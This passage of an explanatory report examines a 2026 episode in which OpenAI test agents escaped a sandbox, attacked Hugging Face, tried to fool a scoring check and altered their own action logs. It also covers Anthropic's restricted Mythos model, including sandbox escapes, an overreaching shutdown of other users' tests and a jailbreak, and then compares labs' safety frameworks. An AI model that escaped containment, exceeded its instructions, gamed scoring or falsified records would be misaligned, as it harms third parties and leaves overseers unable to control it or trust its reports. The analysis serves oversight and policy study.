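OpenAI's reason for lowering its safeguards explains the first row well, since nobody can measure hacking skill while a classifier blocks the hacking. It explains the last row poorly, because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person does not change the agent's score. OpenAI states in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it already had such monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal use of its programming agents. It had not extended them to the test in which it had deliberately removed other protections.

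The unreleased agent therefore had weaker controls. Customers received an agent with several layers of control, while the staff who tested a more persistent one relied mostly on a sandbox. The setting mattered as well as the model. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to the public with its safeguards on.

These findings probably overstate somewhat how well the safeguards work. OpenAI calls some of the experiments preliminary, and it improved its monitor using behaviour seen in this incident. A hundredfold reduction, if it applied evenly, would still have left about seven of the 700 attackers. They would have had much less help from one another, but single agents made several of the key discoveries. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the staff who received an alert in June let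 the run continue.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' private reasoning. They took no payment, though OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in computing credits for their analysis.

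Their agreement covered seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents might have done something worse. It also did not cover how well the safeguards worked, the extent of the damage, or OpenAI's response. Outsiders therefore depend on OpenAI's account for two of the most important claims in this case, the history of missed warnings and the finding that product safeguards would have helped.

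Wijk and colleagues corrected OpenAI's first account of the motive. In July, OpenAI had said the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. But the investigators found that the agents had worked out how to produce the required strings within hours of making contact with one another. The agents believed the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

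The investigators also found agents trying to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 of the records, about 7%, contained altered entries, all apparently small trials. OpenAI reported that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements may cover different runs, but OpenAI's report alone gives a more reassuring picture.

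Wijk and colleagues had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, including details of how it had trained and used the prototype. They state that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they note it in the report. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions about wording and redaction.

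Others had asked for more from the start. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives wanted details of how the attack happened and how the model had justified it to itself. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and asked for $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences.

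OpenAI answered some of these requests in its August report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report still lacked the exact prompt, any code, and the messages the agents had sent. OpenAI quoted some of the messages in a shorter summary published the same day. Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions in general terms, saying that agents had to use only the specified flaw and would fail if they used another. Outsiders therefore know which rule the agents broke but cannot check whether clearer wording would have helped.

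According to The Decoder, METR has also said that a full investigation of this kind would need to include searching the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, removing parts of that data to see how the model's behaviour changes. The July investigators could do neither. They could not even question the prototype, because OpenAI had encrypted and isolated it. This was sensible containment, but it made the behaviour harder to study.

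### An ordinary security failure?

Much of this incident resembled an ordinary break-in. OpenAI let thousands of agents share one internal service, ignored an alert, and restarted work before it understood what had gone wrong. In its report, OpenAI concludes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and recommends old precautions such as least privilege and separation between systems. On this reading, a developer with better security could have run the same prototype safely.

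Some security experts were sceptical of how OpenAI presented the incident. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the first announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Describing a lapse as an unprecedented display of a model's skill may draw attention away from the lapse. This is a fair criticism of the announcement, but it does not show whether the model was unusually hard to contain.

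The best evidence that it was comes from what happened after the repair. Responders brought the service back early on 6 July with the known flaw blocked. The first few attempts to get out failed, but agents were on the internet again within two days and later found other weaknesses. Repairing a known flaw usually stops an ordinary program that depends on it, but here thousands of agents kept looking for another one.

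OpenAI also found that agents which reasoned for longer were more likely to join in. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one: (93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700). Some of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible to solve as intended. The model that posted its result on GitHub had also kept going where earlier models gave up.

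Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors also examined how OpenAI scored the July test, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which summarises a Fortune article from October. An agent with an impossible task had little to lose by cheating, because it got the same failing result whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating.

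Suppose success scores 1 point, honest failure 0, and being caught cheating −c, and let q be the chance that cheating succeeds. The expected score from cheating is then q − (1 − q)c. If c is 0, cheating scores better on average than honest failure whenever q is above 0. If c is 1, it does so only when cheating succeeds more than half the time. The July evaluation was not training the models, so this scoring could affect their behavior only through habits they had already learned or through their reasoning about the test.

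Some evidence counts against blaming the prototype alone. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and on 19 July a third model, also never intended for release, gained administrator access to an OpenAI system in a separate run, using material that earlier agents had left behind. The prototype accounted for 95% of the attackers, but this does not show that it was more inclined to attack unless one knows what share of all the agents ran on it. OpenAI also quotes several agents that recognised the attack as wrong and refused to join, and these may include agents running on both the prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol.

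The two readings explain different parts of the case. Ordinary security failures explain why the activity lasted from May to July, and stopping the run in June would probably have prevented this attack. The model's persistence explains why there was so much activity to stop and why the repair soon failed. Researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. A laboratory that trains a model to keep trying should test its sandbox against that model rather than rely on how well the sandbox contained earlier ones.

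OpenAI blamed "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination may have been unexpected, but OpenAI knew about each part before the July runs began. It had trained the model to be persistent, its own results showed which tasks no model had solved, and a team had seen the messages in May.

None of this measures larger dangers. Delangue, whose company was the victim, said in November that he considered the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe "close to zero", according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Even if his estimate is right, a secret prototype can harm a company that has never heard of it.

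### Repairs, and what has come out since August

OpenAI's corrective steps address most of the failures in the chronology:

- **Isolation.** Risky code now runs on separate virtual machines, with two independent sets of network controls around it.
- **Monitoring.** OpenAI requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and tests with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whether or not it plans to release the model.
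- **Authority to stop.** After a severe alert, responders should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.
- **Training.** OpenAI is rewarding models for reporting that a task is broken, asking for help or stopping.

Under the third step, staff would have had to justify continuing the run on 27 June, whereas at the time they needed a reason to stop it and did not think they had one. OpenAI also paused some training and later changed its wider policies on training and internal use.

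If California's allegations about an episode on 20 September are accurate, OpenAI noticed an escape much faster under its new arrangements than before but was still slow to end it. IBTimes UK reports the state's allegation that an agent running on another internal research model left its sandbox during training and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, compared with eight days in July, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours before people stepped in.

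OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page with findings up to September, that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem. It now attributes the break-in to models that resorted to unacceptable methods on hard tasks. The attack on Hugging Face remains the most severe case it has found.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that this was far from the only such case. His complaint against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, says the company admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

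Anews' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta as calling the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth before safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. Axios noted in August that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins by their own models during testing. These disclosures make it less likely that OpenAI was uniquely careless, but they do not excuse the decision of 27 June.

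Officials have not given much weight to the prototype's unreleased status. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a statement from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office on behalf of 15 states, says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July. OpenAI did not release it in the usual sense, since it gave no outsider access to the model. California's public nuisance claim concerns unsafe development, training and testing, so it does not depend on whether OpenAI ever meant to sell the model.

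## Claude Mythos Preview, a model withheld from the public

On 7 April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public because it considered the model too good at hacking for general use. It offered the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic announced its limit in advance and gave reasons, whereas OpenAI mentioned only after the damage that its prototype was not meant for release.

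### The decision and the evidence for it

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, and its terms restricted partners to security work. They used the model through Anthropic's servers or those of three cloud companies, so they did not need the weights. Anthropic calls the model "unreleased" in the announcement, although around 50 organisations could use it.

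Anthropic explained the decision in the model's system card, the document in which a laboratory reports a model's tests, known failures and safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision only to "we" and names no person or committee. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model changes Anthropic's assessment of its risks. The card does not specify whether the officer also decided who could use Mythos Preview, or who could reverse that decision.

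The main evidence came from real software, in which Anthropic used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model could often write a working attack as well. In one test, it had to turn known crashes in an older version of Firefox into attacks. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts, but Mythos Preview did it reliably. However, the test left out Firefox's sandbox and other defences, so a success would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

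Outside testers reported that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours, though the simulation lacked many of a real network's defences. The model failed on a simulation of industrial systems and found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The evidence of danger was therefore strongest for poorly defended targets.

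A footnote in the system card states that Anthropic's release framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed four risks: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models that act against their developer's intentions, and AI that greatly speeds up research. It judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low. Hacking was not among the four risks, so Anthropic withheld the model by choice, and the policy set no conditions for ending the restriction.

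To prevent misuse for hacking, Anthropic relied mainly on choosing who could use the model. It monitored partners' requests for signs of misuse but did not block them, because blocking would also have stopped legitimate security work.

### A day of tests before internal use

Anthropic's staff started using an early version widely on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic first limited access to a small group for 24 hours to check whether the model might damage the company's systems, a step it had never taken with an earlier model. The group ran about a dozen sets of tests at once, including one that replayed a week of real requests from staff who program with agents and another that tried to get the model to steal its own weights. Research leaders reviewed the findings before they allowed wider use.

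The testers found no sign that the model was pursuing its own goals, but they missed the worst of its later behavior. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test on a shared server, and it stopped every user's similar tests, despite a warning to be careful. In another case, testers asked an early version to leave its sandbox, and it did, then posted about its success on public websites without being asked.

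A one-day review can easily miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's later monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, testers who examined 1,000 responses would have about a 10% chance of seeing an attempt, and would need to examine about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Anthropic also says that its automated tests do not imitate very long sessions well, and that a small group cannot try as many kinds of work as a whole company. OpenAI learned a similar lesson from the model that posted its result on GitHub. Anthropic still thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, with more realistic tests.

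It also urged its partners not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could do harm that would be hard to reverse, but following this advice was voluntary.

### The unauthorised access

The restriction apparently failed on its first day. *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (The Next Web, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 21 April that members of a private group on the chat service Discord had been using Mythos Preview regularly since the day it was announced. One member's job at an Anthropic contractor helped the group get in. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report and had not used the model for cyberattacks.

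Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through the systems of one of its outside suppliers. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the supplier's. It did not confirm who the users were, when they got in or what they did.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the access lasted at least 14 days. Neither the report nor Anthropic's statement gives the end date or establishes whether anyone else got in the same way. It is also unclear from Anthropic's statement whether the company had noticed anything before Bloomberg asked. The claim that the group acted out of harmless curiosity comes from the group itself.

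The group reportedly had use of the model, not a copy of its weights, so Anthropic could shut it out after finding the route.

### Partners and contractors

David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". By his count only about 40 companies had access, but he thought that meant thousands of people. He also concluded that if a random online group could get in, China must already have done so, which is a reasonable worry but not evidence that it did.

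The risk of an outsider gaining access grows with the number of organisations in the programme. If each organisation had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 did so would be about 40%. In June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations, which would raise the chance to about 87% on the same assumptions. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. That should lower the risk per organisation, but it would have to fall to about 0.25% for all 200 to bring the total back to 40%.

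The Discord group reportedly gained access in April through a contractor that worked for Anthropic, so vetting partners more carefully would not have been enough. A developer that chooses secure partners can still overlook a supplier that has access for some routine purpose. It therefore has to apply the same rules to suppliers as to partners, including a list of the people who may use the model. Conjecture kept such lists for its secret projects.

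Anthropic's monitors looked for dangerous requests, so they had little chance of detecting an intruder who made none. To catch such a person, a developer also has to check who is using the model. By November 2026, Anthropic was keeping records of the use of Mythos models for 30 days by default, according to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Investigators can use such records to review past activity after they discover an intruder, although some customers are exempt from the record-keeping.

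All of this conflicts with the programme's purpose. Anthropic wanted as many defenders as possible to use the model, but every new defender gave attackers another possible way to gain access to it.

### A public version after nine weeks

In April Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available, though it eventually wanted to let the public use models of the same class. It first needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them on a less risky Claude Opus model before that. It did not set a date or a score that the safeguards had to reach, and it did not name an outside judge.

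The limit then changed quickly.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announced access for about 150 more |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspended both new models for everyone |
| 26 June | The US government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations |
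| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide |
| 6 October | Anthropic opened three levels of access for which security professionals could apply |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about hacking or dangerous biology and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic made the public release less than three months after it considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

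On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that general release would require highly robust safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop". Fable 5 came out seven days later, and that week is the hardest part of the timeline to explain. Work on the safeguards was already under way, since Anthropic says it doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before the launch.

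The two statements may also refer to different things. In the June post, Anthropic wanted safeguards precise enough to separate attack from defence. Fable 5's classifiers avoid much of the need for that precision by also blocking a great deal of harmless security work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described the result as a version of Mythos that would not carry out cybersecurity tasks. On this reading, Anthropic released most of what the model could do and withheld the capabilities that had worried it, which is a sensible compromise but does not quite meet the condition it had described a week earlier.

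### The suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department placed export controls, which are legal limits on supplying technology to foreigners, on both models. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, says Amazon reportedly shared the findings with the administration, but it names the model as Mythos 5.

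Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. When it repeated the exercise, several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. This is the right comparison, because a jailbreak adds little danger if it only unlocks what people can already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, to defend its product.

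Politics may have played a part. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recalls that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after a dispute over the terms of a Pentagon contract. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by describing its product as "a munition in every press release". There is some evidence that the government's concern extended beyond Anthropic. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

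Anthropic trained another classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Outsiders who can use a restricted model can leak it, but they can also report faults that the developer has missed or considers too small to matter. In April, unauthorised users apparently gained access through a contractor. In June, a partner found a gap in the public version's safeguards within days.

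### What defenders gained

Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, the public version. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said in April that it had used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws. By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic. The number repaired matters more, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them. Some of the 10,000 were probably still unrepaired when Fable 5 came out.

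The delay was more useful than the year Ozyrus kept his agent design private, because the people who needed to prepare knew about the danger and could use the model. OpenAI had made a similar argument for releasing GPT-2 in stages, but few people outside its partnerships had anything specific to do with the extra time.

Most defenders still had to wait for access. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, at least a thousand times the programme's membership. Its choice of partners partly made up for this, because a repair to Firefox or Linux also protects people outside Project Glasswing. But a small hospital with its own outdated software gained much less.

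Some people doubted that the danger was as great as Anthropic claimed. Altman, who runs a competitor, called the publicity "fear-based marketing". Anthropic did benefit from the attention. But Mozilla's repairs are evidence that the model's skill was real, and a restriction can be a sensible precaution even if it is also good publicity.

Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Continuing to withhold Mythos Preview after that would have protected little.

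### Who decides when the limit ends

Anthropic alone decided that its safeguards had become good enough for a public release, and it had a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion. Kahn reports that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier in June, soon after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. This does not show that Anthropic lowered its standard, but outsiders could not have noticed if it had, because in April it had published no standard to compare the safeguards with. A developer can avoid this problem by stating in advance which tests the safeguards must pass and letting somebody else run them.

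The government's order was a poor example of an outside check. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, so the company first had to find out what it was expected to fix. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases if it uses a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

After the dispute, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and to the safeguards around them. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards during the suspension and agreed, in Anthropic's words, that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each one on four points:

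- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how little effort it takes to use;
- how easily other people could find it.

A shared scale would make it harder for either side to exaggerate or play down a jailbreak's severity to suit its own interests. But Anthropic offered these measures voluntarily, and they give the testers no power to stop a release.

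By November 2026 Anthropic was still restricting its Mythos models to vetted organisations, while the public could use the latest Fable model, which was again built on the same underlying model as Mythos. Anthropic's ordinary products had meanwhile become skilled at hacking too. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 67.6% on one of the company's own hacking tests, against 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Anthropic no longer withholds models with that level of skill, so the public depends on the safeguards it puts around Opus 5.5.

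## How laboratories release experimental tool-using systems

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, it went beyond what its own written policy required. For most releases, the large laboratories rely on such a policy, called a release framework, which links tests of dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a model needs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow roughly the same procedure. The laboratory names capabilities that could lead to severe harm, sets a threshold for each, and tests its models. If a model may have reached a threshold, the laboratory has to show that its safeguards are good enough.

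A laboratory's framework is still largely a self-imposed limit, since the laboratory wrote it and can rewrite it. But once the rules are published, outsiders can check a release against them. While Ozyrus kept his agent design private, nobody could check his decision this way, because nobody knew he had made one.

### Which capabilities have thresholds

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have safety frameworks that cover different dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

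| Does the framework set a threshold for this? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Speeding up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models that act against their developer's intentions | Yes | No separate threshold | Yes, combined with AI research |
| Manipulating people | No | No | Yes |

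Anthropic has two thresholds for weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon of this kind. OpenAI has two levels for each of its three capabilities. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one rated Critical could open new routes. In biology, High means the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

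Laboratories cannot test these definitions directly, because that would mean helping novices build weapons. Testers use substitutes, such as difficult questions about laboratory work, and someone then has to judge what the scores mean.

Applying the threshold for AI research takes even more judgement. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed means making two normal years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two normal years bring 9 × 9 = 81 times, so a year at double speed has to bring about 81 times, not 18.

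In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out an earlier version of this threshold, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors it had met the current version, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

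The difference could affect whether Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report, its regular public assessment of its models. The review is required if the report covers a model that has crossed this threshold and the public version leaves out important information. If no single model has crossed it, Anthropic may not yet have to get that review.

### From a rating to a release

The safeguards become stricter at higher levels. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to block dangerous requests with classifiers, exempt only trusted users, reward people who report jailbreaks, and protect the model's weights. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and also during development for a model rated Critical.

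A Critical rating does not rule out release. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November 2026 OpenAI gave a few vetted customers a model built to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI planned to offer it within weeks to all approved customers in its programme for authorised security work.

The frameworks are vaguer about how well a safeguard has to work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, objects that OpenAI's sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". Anthropic used to list specific controls for future models but found this too rigid. It now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained, and admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good one. A flexible standard can keep up with new kinds of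 attack better than a fixed list, but outsiders have a harder time showing that a laboratory has failed to meet it.

Senior staff make the final decision at each company:

- **Anthropic.** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and decide whether to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors would impose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company, must also approve the report.
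- **OpenAI.** An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, the company says it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outside release.
- **Google DeepMind.** A designated internal body has to approve a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough, before broad release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* nonetheless calls the new section on governance "thin".

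Outsiders have a smaller role in releases. Google DeepMind writes on its page about the framework that it involves them "where required or appropriate", which lets the company decide in most cases. Anthropic's rules are more detailed. It shows complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, and about once a year it pays an outside organisation to check whether it followed its own procedures. Outside reviewers of a risk report may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release.

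A laboratory that agrees to outside review may still limit what its reviewers can report. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks in 2026 to estimate how fast the company was improving its models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR put the pace at about twice that of a year earlier, but could not give more detailed estimates because of Anthropic's redactions. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

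### Does a new tool require a new assessment?

A better scaffold can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights, because it lets the model do more, as Auto-GPT did for GPT-4. A framework that applied only to new models would therefore miss many new agents.

OpenAI's framework addresses the release of tool-using systems most directly. It covers agents that substantially extend what OpenAI's systems can do. It also covers existing models when their release conditions change so much, for example through significant new features, that the earlier assessment no longer fits. Adding a browser would probably qualify, while adding a calculator would not, but OpenAI decides which changes count.

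Anthropic's policy requires a separate analysis when the company releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but it does not list tools or scaffolds as a trigger. From October 2024 until the February 2026 rewrite, the policy also required a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's main training, which could include better scaffolds. Anthropic now publishes a risk report on all its public models every three to six months, so the next report should cover a new tool even if nobody thinks it warrants a separate analysis.

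Each risk report describes the situation on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic launched a tool the day after that date and published its next report six months after the last one, nearly seven months could pass before a risk report covered the tool. Anthropic could test the tool earlier, but the policy does not require it to.

Google DeepMind aims to detect dangerous capabilities throughout a model's life, not only at launch. That wording is broad enough to cover a model that is given a new tool. Whether the company detects dangerous capabilities that the tool adds depends largely on how often it repeats its tests and whether the model has the tool during them.

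The law may set a firmer rule. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets legal requirements, including those of the EU's AI Act. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its reports on the most capable models if further training changes what they can do or new integrations increase the risk. It must also consider at least every six months whether the reports need updating. Connecting a model to a user's bank account could increase the risk, though OpenAI would still make the first judgement about whether it did.

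None of this binds outsiders who build their own scaffolds. Steinberger could connect OpenClaw to a laboratory's model without assessing anything. The laboratory can test its model with powerful scaffolds before release, but it cannot test every combination of tools that others will later assemble.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The agent could browse websites, run code, and read a user's email or files through connectors to other services. OpenAI already offered a browser agent called Operator, but the new agent was available to more users and could run commands in a terminal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* gives both changes as reasons for additional safeguards.

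#### Tests and the biology rating

OpenAI first tested whether the agent would produce forbidden content, and then looked for dangerous capabilities. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, the product's entry in the catalogue by Staufer and colleagues, lists the main tests:

- **Biology.** SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, ran its own tests and tried to get around the safeguards.
- **Hacking.** The agent attempted hacking puzzles and attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI did not disclose which ones it used.
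- **Working alone.** The agent tried to reproduce published AI research, repair software, make code changes taken from OpenAI's own work, and answer interview questions for research engineers.

OpenAI rated the agent High in biology and chemistry but called this a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who also could not say for sure but thought releasing the agent without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

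The agent's test scores alone do not explain its High rating. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the system card, found that the agent performed about as well on OpenAI's tests as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had released three months before without that rating. There are reasonable grounds for treating the agent differently, since an agent that can search for papers, read them and run an analysis may give a novice more help than its test answers suggest. OpenAI may also have grown less confident that any recent model was below the threshold.

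A precautionary rating reverses the usual burden of proof, because the company has to act unless it can rule out the danger. This is a good rule when a mistake could be catastrophic and the safeguards mainly inconvenience a few biologists. It also gives the company a lot of discretion, since OpenAI's threshold did not specify how much uncertainty justified the rating. Leahy similarly made his decision about GPT-2 without evidence that his copy was dangerous, but a High rating obliged OpenAI to add specific safeguards.

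According to Fortune, the agent refused requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and other systems flagged suspicious requests for experts to review. One automated monitor picked out conversations about biology, and a second checked the answers for dangerous information. OpenAI also offered outsiders a bug bounty for finding ways around the biology safeguards. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the High rating a "significant step".

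#### Confirmations and limits

Alongside the biology safeguards, OpenAI limited the agent's everyday actions. It trained the agent to ask the user before doing anything with significant consequences, such as making a purchase. The user had to watch during some tasks, including sending email. The agent refused some risky tasks altogether, such as bank transfers.

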